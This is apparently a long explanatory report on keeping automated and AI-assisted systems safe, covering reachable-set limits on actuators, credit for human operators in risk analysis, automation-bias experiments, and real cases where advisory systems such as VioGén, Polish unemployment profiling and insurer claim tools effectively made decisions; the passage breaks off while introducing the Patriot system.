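Control engineers analyze sequences of commands by calculating a reachable set. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) defines it as all the states a system can be in after a given number of steps, for a given set of starting states, allowed commands and possible disturbances. The gate's state is how far it is open, while a car's would include at least position and speed. The worst case over a sequence of commands is the most harmful state in the reachable set.

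Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse, starting from the unsafe states and finding every state that could lead to them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey of ways to prove that robots behave safely, describes the result as a backward reachable set. It helps engineers decide when a person must step in. If a watcher at the dam needs five minutes to get to the switch, the gate will travel another 0.5 m in that time, so they must set off before it passes 1.5 m. With the faster motor, the gate travels 2.5 m in five minutes, so a watcher who sets off as it starts to open will arrive too late.

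Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, use reachable sets to choose limits for actuators. They describe a system by the equation

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Fx*ₖ + *Gu*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the state at step *k*, and *u*ₖ is the list of commands, one for each actuator. The matrix *F* describes how the state changes without commands, and *G* describes how the commands change it. Each command has a maximum size. The question is which states an attacker could reach by choosing any commands within those limits. The answer also applies to a faulty program, because the calculation does not depend on why the commands were chosen.

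Calculating the exact set of states the system can reach is usually too hard, so analysts enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is certain to contain it. If the ellipsoid contains no unsafe state, the system is safe, as *Power System CBFs* (2026) points out for a similar method used on electricity grids. If it does contain one, the test is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach that state.

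The worst case depends greatly on how the system behaves when left alone. In a stable system, which settles down after a disturbance, limited commands keep the state within a limited region forever. In an unstable system, such as a broom balanced on a hand, Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set has no bound, because a small push grows by itself. Limiting the size of the commands then does not limit the harm, and it may prevent a good controller from catching the broom. The gate is between these cases, since it stays where the last command left it and small commands add up.

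For a stable system, the engineer can lower the limits on the actuators until the shape enclosing all the states the system can reach only just touches the dangerous ones. In a small example with two actuators, Kafash and colleagues kept the system out of one dangerous region by cutting the actuators to 97% and 72% of their original range. Avoiding a second dangerous region as well meant cutting them to 47% and 28%. How far the actuators must be restricted therefore depends heavily on where the dangerous states are.

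Another simulation had three vehicles driving in a row at 60 km/h, with a target gap of one metre. Each vehicle measured its distance from the others with its own sensors and received additional acceleration commands over a wireless network. After 25 seconds, an attacker took over the network commands. When these commands could change the acceleration by around 1 m/s², two of the vehicles collided. With the calculated safe limits of about 0.2 m/s², the same attack caused no collision, but the vehicles took longer to reach the right speed.

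The guarantee covers only the network commands. The equations assume that the vehicles' own distance-keeping works, and a fault there would change *F*, so the calculation would no longer apply. Bounds on individual machines are also not always enough. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) warn in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a control system containing AI can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. If two rivers meet above a town and each has a dam whose gate opens no more than 2 m, the town can flood while both gates stay within their limits, so the reachable set has to cover both dams.

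A limit on the actuator requires no proof about the neural network controlling it. An engineer could still try to get a smaller reachable set by including the network in the calculation. A well-trained spillway program presumably won't issue every command in *U*, and proving this would allow looser limits. But the survey of robot verification reports that such proofs have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as quadcopters and simplified cars. Many of the tools can't handle the larger kinds of network in current use.

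### How much credit does a person get?

Engineers in the chemical and oil industries quantify human intervention using a method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous fault will occur and multiply that by the probability that each safeguard fails. For example, if a fault occurs once in ten years, an operator misses one alarm in ten and a relief valve fails once in 100 times, the accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. Multiplying by these probabilities lowers the estimated frequency of the accident but does not change its severity.

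An operator who responds to an alarm is usually credited with reducing risk tenfold. That is the most that HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recognises for an ordinary safety alarm. A plant can claim a larger reduction only if the alarm and the operator's response meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems, which are normally automatic.

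This is more cautious than Smith's assumption, because a tenfold reduction means the operator fails one time in ten, a hundred times as often as in Smith's fault trees.

Even the tenfold credit has conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, a conference paper by safety consultants, would grant it without further calculation only if all of the following hold:

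- the operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act
- there are explicit instructions on when and how to respond
- a critical or emergency response doesn't involve several people
- the operator can see whether the action is working

They also recommend allowing the operator no more than half the time available before harm occurs. At the dam, flooding starts after 20 minutes, so the operator would have at most ten. The watcher who acts at minute 15 prevents the flood but would still exceed this limit.

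A plant that doesn't meet one of the four conditions can estimate the failure rate instead. Bridges and colleagues start from 0.0008, which they take to be the lowest human error rate, and multiply it by factors for practice and working conditions. By their formula, an operator who practises a response once a year in otherwise good conditions fails about 2% of the time. If the time available is barely adequate, the rate is ten times higher, about 22%, which is too high for the response to be credited. Practising ten times a year would lower it to about 5%, which is low enough. They regard good conditions on every factor as very rare.

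One of their exclusions matters particularly for narrow AI. An operator's response can't count as a layer of protection if the operator has to diagnose a novel fault. Plants have written instructions for alarms they expect, such as a high temperature or a low level. A learned system may go wrong in a way that nobody wrote instructions for, and under this rule a reviewer's response wouldn't count if the reviewer had to work out what happened from scratch.

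The evidence for the tenfold figure is weaker than its wide use suggests. Bridges and colleagues describe drills at three companies, in which a supervisor or engineer handed operators a card naming a critical alarm and timed their response. All 98 tests succeeded, with average times of two to seven minutes against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. This is a good result, but the operators did not have to notice the alarm themselves, and they faced no real emergency. The tests also covered 12 different responses, four of which were tested only five times each. Five successes in a row are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Pooling all 98 tests would lower that bound to about 3%, if the responses are similar enough to pool.

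Practitioners disagree about how much risk reduction to credit to an operator's response to an alarm. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, some analysts credit none and others credit more than a factor of ten. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants that claim a 90% chance of a successful response do enough to ensure it.

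Car makers use a different method to separate human intervention from the severity of harm. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are. An attentive driver can improve the controllability rating but doesn't change the severity rating. At the dam, the watcher would affect controllability, while a steel stop could reduce severity.

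### When the reviewer and the program share a fault

All of these calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Process engineers apply this condition strictly, and Bridges and colleagues count two safeguards as independent only if no single failure can disable both.

In one example, a plant draws liquid from a set of storage tanks, and an operator watches the level and switches to another tank before the first runs low. The hazard is that the operator, relying on the level reading, switches too late. The tanks had a low-level alarm, inspected every year under government rules, but the analysis gave it no credit as a safeguard because it was "part of the cause". The analysis could credit a separate pair of level sensors because they had their own alarm and left more than 60 minutes to switch tanks. Even then, the plant had to write instructions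 and have each operator practise them once a year.

A reviewer at the dam who reads the same level sensor as the program is in the position of the first alarm. Suppose that 10% of the program's wrong commands come from a faulty sensor, and that the reviewer, seeing the same false reading, approves all of them. The reviewer still approves only 1% of the rest. The overall approval rate is then

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

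or about 11%. What looked like a hundredfold reduction is about ninefold. Training the reviewer hardly helps, because even perfect judgement on the other 90% of wrong commands would leave a tenfold reduction. A second reviewer with the same screen would add little either. Gregorian and Yoo build a similar caution into their scoring, where two safeguards of the same kind earn no more credit than one.

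Bridges and colleagues also don't rely on operators to correct their own mistakes. Whatever caused the error, such as fatigue, distraction or a bad instruction, is probably still there a few minutes later. By this rule, a dam's owner can't rely on the operator who approved a wrong gate command to stop the gate at minute 15. The owner would need a second person, preferably with a different gauge.

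The 63% chance of at least one approval in 100 wrong requests also assumes that the reviews are independent of each other. If one hidden cause decided all 100 reviews, the reviewer would approve either every wrong request or none. With the same 1% error rate, the average would still be one wrong approval. The chance of any approval would fall to 1%, but when it happened there would be 100 wrong openings instead of one or two.

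A limit can also share a fault with the program it restricts. The steel stop is independent of the level sensor because it responds only to the gate's position. A software rule that calculates the largest permitted opening from the reservoir level would use the same faulty sensor as the program, so it would permit the full 6 m just when the program wrongly commanded it.

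## How often do people stop a wrong recommendation?

The last section assumed that a reviewer approves 1% of a program's wrong requests. In experiments, people follow wrong recommendations far more often than that, sometimes more than half the time. But they don't approve everything automatically, since they also reject plenty of correct advice.

Psychologists call the tendency to go along with the machine automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Under gated execution, an operator can refuse the spillway program's request for a full opening on a dry day. But if the program misses a flood, it sends no request, and the operator has to notice the rising water without help.

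### Flight simulators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known early experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

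Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. They did this even though they guessed that the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time.

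The aid still raised the students' overall accuracy from about 84% to about 89%, but it also led them to make a kind of mistake that students without it hardly ever made.

If a dam operator approved 65% of wrong requests, review would cut the expected harm from them by only about a third. If the decisions were independent, the operator would have an 88% chance of approving at least one of two wrong requests. The 65% figure may not hold in a control room, because the participants were students earning course credit with nothing at stake.

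Professionals don't clearly do better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues with pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that wasn't burning, and 75% of the pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

People could make these errors because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it and trust the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call these weak and strong automation bias. Skitka tried to distinguish them using a written version of the engine fire. She told 70 students that the computer recommended shutting off engine 1, that the gauges pointed to engine 2, and how reliable each source was. The bias disappeared, with an average of 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the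 gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and most students chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check their gauges, rather than checked them and trusted the computer anyway. But the students in the written version were given the gauge readings, and checking for such evidence is a large part of a real reviewer's job.

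Noticing a fault is useful only if the person can then take over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task with different amounts of automation, and the automation failed several times. While it was working, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, they recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. This favors advice over direct control at the dam, because an operator who works the gate every day should be readier to take over than one who watches a motor do it.

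The same experiment gives less support to the idea that computers shouldn't choose the action. When the computer chose, people had less work and understood the situation better. This conflicts with Onnasch and Wickens's pooled result from 2014, which found that the losses were most likely once automation began selecting actions.

### Doctors with wrong advice

In a 2012 review of automation bias in health care, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled four studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an error of commission by 26% compared with no advice. If doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

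Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
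|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop is measured from their accuracy with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions, so part of it comes from losing a good hint. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated.

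A real product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but radiologists might not catch a larger share of its mistakes. The review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) notes that accurate systems build trust, which makes people less likely to check them. If so, reviewers may be least alert when a system with a long good record makes a rare error. This is a problem for the worst case, because an excellent narrow system would make its largest errors only rarely.

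Another mammography experiment tracked where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. That fits Skitka's explanation that people stop searching for evidence, though the radiologists could also have looked less because they had already decided.

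The newest trials use chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

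The doctors given planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so this average understates the effect of the wrong ones. If the planted errors caused the entire loss, scores on those three cases fell by about 28 points. But as with the mammograms, the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice.

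*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level measured without advice.

Experience helps in most of these studies. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment on breast imaging, compared residents at two stages of training and found much lower odds of automation bias among the more advanced (odds ratio 0.09). It included only about 20 residents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. However, Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study by Mosier's team in which experienced pilots were more prone than novices to errors of omission.

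Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised trials of chatbots as diagnostic aids used written cases or structured tasks instead of a live consultation. A doctor in a clinic can question the patient again or order another test, which should make a wrong recommendation easier to catch. But the doctor also has less time when other patients are waiting, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

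Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It can't show how common automation bias is, because it includes only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. It mostly leaves out experiments in which people ignored a computer's good advice.

### People who resist advice

Doctors who prescribe electronically override most of the drug-safety alerts they see. But an override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes, doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations the reviewer catches. Suppose the spillway program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and the operator rejects 100. The override rate is 10% whether those 100 include all of the wrong ones or none. Operators who dismiss alerts by habit may also dismiss an important one.

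There is good evidence that people fail to use correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a trial comparing doctors who could use a chatbot with doctors who had only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among 50 doctors, those with the chatbot had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The chatbot working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so having access to it gave doctors almost none of the possible benefit.

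*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes a psychiatry experiment that found both too much and too little reliance on recommendations. Clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine learning system. On average, they did no better with recommendations than without, and worse than the system alone. When a recommendation was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who had none. The review also reports an experiment in which people chose between human and algorithmic forecasts of songs' success. After watching the algorithm make mistakes, they tended to prefer the human forecasts, even though the humans' error rate was up to twice as high.

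De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest that the kind of task partly explains these opposite results. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle work out the answer, and resistance in forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong. The spillway program does both, since it reads the current water level and predicts the next day's rain.

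Judges also depart from algorithmic advice. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, people expected risk scores to reduce pretrial jailing in American courts, but the scores had little or no effect, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed them. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. These overrides widened the racial gap in jailing and did not guard against error.

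### A hotline with faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the program predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation. Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

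A software fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, often as zero, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 calls.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those labeled by mistake. The difference suggests that they noticed some of the errors, though they still followed most of the mistaken labels. Following a mistaken label wasn't necessarily a bad decision, because a family that fell just short of the threshold may well have needed a visit.

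They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The outcomes support these decisions, since social workers accepted more than half of the underrated families who were investigated for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

### Are gross errors easier to catch?

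The worst case depends more on how often reviewers catch the largest errors than on how often they catch errors overall. If reviewers missed small errors but reliably stopped large ones, an approval step would reduce the worst-case error as well as the average. Few of the experiments directly test whether reviewers catch large errors more reliably, and their results conflict.

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found the opposite of what a designer would hope for in an experiment they summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In it, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from a human, and the researchers had matched the two estimates so that they were almost identical.

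Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this by seven percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant for the model's estimates alone. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and they tended to change them by less when they did.

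In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers caught large errors when the score was too low. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. Even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate as when the label appeared. They showed no similar ability to spot scores that were too high, except in the highest band.

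The difference probably comes from what the reviewers could see. A hotline worker who has heard the call and can read the family's records has reason to doubt a very low score. The students had only a short profile of each person. Someone whose profile suggests an average result may have done very well or very badly, so an estimate could be far off without looking odd.

Whether people stop a wrong recommendation can depend on the direction of the error as well as its size. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland, where clerical mistakes had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent crimes. Similarly, a dam operator who worries about campers on the bank might question every recommendation to open the gate wide and accept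 every recommendation to keep it shut, even in a flood, when keeping it shut could be dangerous.

Higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful either. In Skitka's written scenario, students made the same choices whether the nearest airport was close or far away, though shutting down the wrong engine would be much more dangerous far from one. Most pilots in the 1992 experiment shut down the wrong engine despite the obvious danger. The headline results of the chatbot trials average over all the planted errors, so they can't be used to compare high and low stakes.

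A reviewer is most likely to stop a large error when something other than the program's output makes it look wrong. Without such a sign, reviewers are not much more likely to stop a large error than a small one, so the worst case still includes the gate opening fully, even with an approval step.

### What helps reviewers catch errors

Access to independent information is the best-supported explanation for why people catch wrong recommendations. The Allegheny workers could consult records that were correct even when the program's inputs were wrong, which is the kind of independence process engineers require of a second safeguard. Skitka's controlled experiment with a written scenario also supports this explanation, because the bias vanished when the contrary evidence appeared next to the recommendation. The Allegheny workers had also learned to make these decisions before the program arrived,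 and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who have always had a score would do as well. Because nobody assigned these conditions at random, the Allegheny study can't show how much each one contributed.

Telling people to check doesn't seem to work. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Telling them they must verify the aid's directions didn't reduce errors significantly, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Having a second crew member didn't help either, though that person also had multiplication problems to solve.

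Students who were taught how people go wrong with such aids followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job candidates with an AI system, people who learned about the system's possible errors checked its output more thoroughly. But the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors, so training alone isn't enough.

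A warning about a specific recommendation may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI, using six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped.

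Planted errors are also an easy test for the traffic light, because the researchers put them in by hand and there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make the same one, and the light would then be green.

Romeo and Conti found that explanations often don't improve users' decisions, though they may make a system more acceptable to its users. Many designers hope that explanations will help reviewers spot errors, but very technical or very simple ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. Romeo and Conti favour designs that make users check for themselves.

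Asking people to reach a view before they see the advice could plausibly help them reject wrong recommendations, but the evidence is indirect. Barot describes an experiment in which doctors rated advice lower if they thought it came from an AI, yet the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses equally whether it was labelled as AI or human. She suggests that they may have followed it because they hadn't yet formed their own opinion, and reports other research in which advice had less influence when it contradicted a view people already held. But in Friedman and colleagues' study of a diagnostic program, clinicians still gave up their own correct answer for the program's wrong one in 6% of cases.

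Reviewers also need time. Barot reports that people follow an algorithm closely when they have very little time to decide. More time will help only if they can check the recommendation, and people defer more as checking gets harder. For example, an operator who has an hour to decide but no second water gauge can't tell whether a high reading means a flood or a faulty gauge.

Finally, reviewers need the power to refuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the freedom to contradict the program helped in Allegheny County, even though workers needed a supervisor's approval to refuse a mandatory label. That requirement probably had some effect. Before the program arrived, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But the scores were introduced at the same time as the requirement, so the figures don't show how much of the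 increase came from each. Barot points out that refusing is also harder if the organisation treats the algorithm as responsible for the decision, because a person who departs from it then takes the blame for any mistake.

Making reviewers accountable does not always help. In a flight experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making some pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but this could be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Dam operators may also misremember what they checked, so an owner who wants to know whether they check the second gauge should record when they open it.

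## When does an advisory system become the real decision-maker?

A formally advisory system is the de facto controller of a decision if its outputs determine the outcome in practice. A reviewer might then approve nearly any command the system could propose, so the approval step no longer makes the worst possible outcome less severe.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that an advisory system has become the real decision-maker. A dam operator might work out the gate opening alone each morning, then find that the spillway program's figure matches it 99 times in 100. The program has no control over the gate, which would have opened just as far without it. Another operator might also have a 99% acceptance rate but copy the program's figure without looking at the river, so that a different figure would have changed the opening. Acceptance rates are often the only published figures, and they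 can't distinguish between these two operators.

### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a program called VioGén to help decide how much protection to give a woman who reports abuse by a partner. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a group that investigates the social effects of algorithms, describes how it works. An officer fills in a form with 35 items, such as whether the man used a weapon. The program adds up the answers using fixed weights and converts the total to one of five grades, from "unappreciated" to extreme risk. The designers chose the cut-offs partly to match the resources available for protection, so a grade reflects those resources as well as the danger.

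Formally, the officer decides and may raise the program's grade but not lower it. In practice, officers keep the program's grade in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study that Eticas cites. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) reports a similar figure from officials. Eticas concludes that officers treat the grade as more than a recommendation.

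The 95% acceptance rate is weaker evidence for that than it looks. An officer who thinks a grade is too high can't lower it, so the case counts as an acceptance. An officer who thinks it is too low might change an answer on the form instead, which wouldn't count as an override either.

The rules on what police must do after a grade is set are better evidence. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry's current protocol, requires police to apply a set of measures for each grade immediately. Officers may add measures but not omit any. Women with high grades get patrols near their homes and monitoring of the man's movements, while those with low grades mainly get follow-up calls. An officer who leaves the grade unchanged has therefore set the minimum protection. This is closer to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer's choice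 takes effect unless a person objects, than to ordinary advice.

The New York Times reported that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after VioGén assessed them. It found the grades of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom had been given one of the two lowest grades. (*AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives this as 55 of 247, which combines two separate counts.) The program graded one victim, Lobna Hemid, as low risk in January 2022. The police gave her no further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. She had won a restraining order, but when her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because her score was low.

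The ministry replies that homicide is too rare to predict well, and that some of the women died more than a year after their first assessment or at the hands of a different partner. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, though the figures can't show how much of that drop came from the grades rather than from the extra protection and attention that came with them.

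VioGén seems to be a moderately useful predictor, and the danger comes from letting such a predictor determine who gets almost no protection. In 2024, 83% of active cases had a grade that indicated little risk. If the grades carried no information, roughly 83% of the women killed should have had low grades too, but only 56% did. The comparison is rough because the deaths come from earlier years. In 2015, the bottom two grades covered 94% of active cases.

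Officers' overrides can also be wrong. The New York Times reports that Stefany González Escarraman's husband killed her in 2016, about a month after VioGén graded her risk as negligible. A judge had refused her a restraining order, citing the grade and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a ruling against the ministry in September 2020, probably about the same death, but says the program produced "low risk" and the officers reduced it to "unappreciated" without making further enquiries. If that is right, the officers had made the program's mistake worse before the judge relied on it.

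The ministry has since overhauled the system. According to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), VioGén 2 can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her. Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform gives officers more room for judgement. The protocol only partly supports this, because officers can still raise a grade but not lower it, and they are supposed to raise it based on signs that the form doesn't cover.

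### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It relied on personal data and a computer-based interview, in which each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch. Many questions sounded open but had a fixed set of answers. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 permitted answers. Profile I covered 2% of people, profile II 65%, and profile III 33%. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of training and subsidised work, while those in profile III were shut out of most of it.

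The program was officially a decision aid, and the clerk could change the profile. Clerks reportedly did so in fewer than one case in 100, a figure publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The reasons given then included lack of time and worry about how managers would react.

The clerks don't seem to have accepted the program's results out of trust. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Laboratory experiments on automation bias mostly concern people who believe the machine or don't check it, whereas many Polish offices apparently had a low opinion of the program and still let its results stand.

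AlgorithmWatch adds that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that people had no right to appeal their profile, although some complained through the administrative courts or authorities. It is uncertain how much people lost by being put in profile III. In 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people got a place on any such programme, so many of those in profile III would probably have received nothing anyway.

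Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system could use. The government scrapped profiling after losing. The outcome didn't depend on whether the clerks or the program had been making the decisions.

### Health insurers in the United States

The insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the treatment. If they match an approved list, the program approves payment automatically. If they don't, a company doctor can reject the claim without opening the patient's file. The doctor formally decides that the treatment wasn't medically necessary.

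ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained company records showing that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at the same pace. Nobody can judge medical necessity in 1.2 seconds, so the list of approved matches determined the outcome of these claims and the doctors only signed the rejections.

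Cigna says PxDx checks the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. According to PBS, Cigna also says a rejection shouldn't cost patients anything extra if they use doctors in its network. ProPublica found patients with unexpected bills. A wrong rejection would usually cost money rather than harm someone's health, though patients who can't pay may avoid treatment later. Cigna members have sued in California, and The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

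UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the tool only helps staff tell families and care providers what assistance a patient may need. The company says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

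Patients and their heirs allege in a 2023 lawsuit that the tool was used to cut off care their doctors thought necessary. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which reported a company goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If managers enforced that goal, employees could change a projected 20-day stay by less than five hours, whatever the tool's official role.

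The plaintiffs also say that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The reversal rate isn't the error rate for all denials, because patients presumably appeal the most doubtful ones. The low appeal rate matters more for de facto control, because it means almost nobody outside the company checked the denials.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven requests for internal documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) still described the case as a "putative class action", meaning that the court had not yet approved it as a claim on behalf of all affected members.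 The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether to approve it to 14 September. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* shows that in August the parties were disputing whether members could claim back part of their premiums.

### The Patriot and Lavender

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects on its radar and recommends which ones to shoot down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

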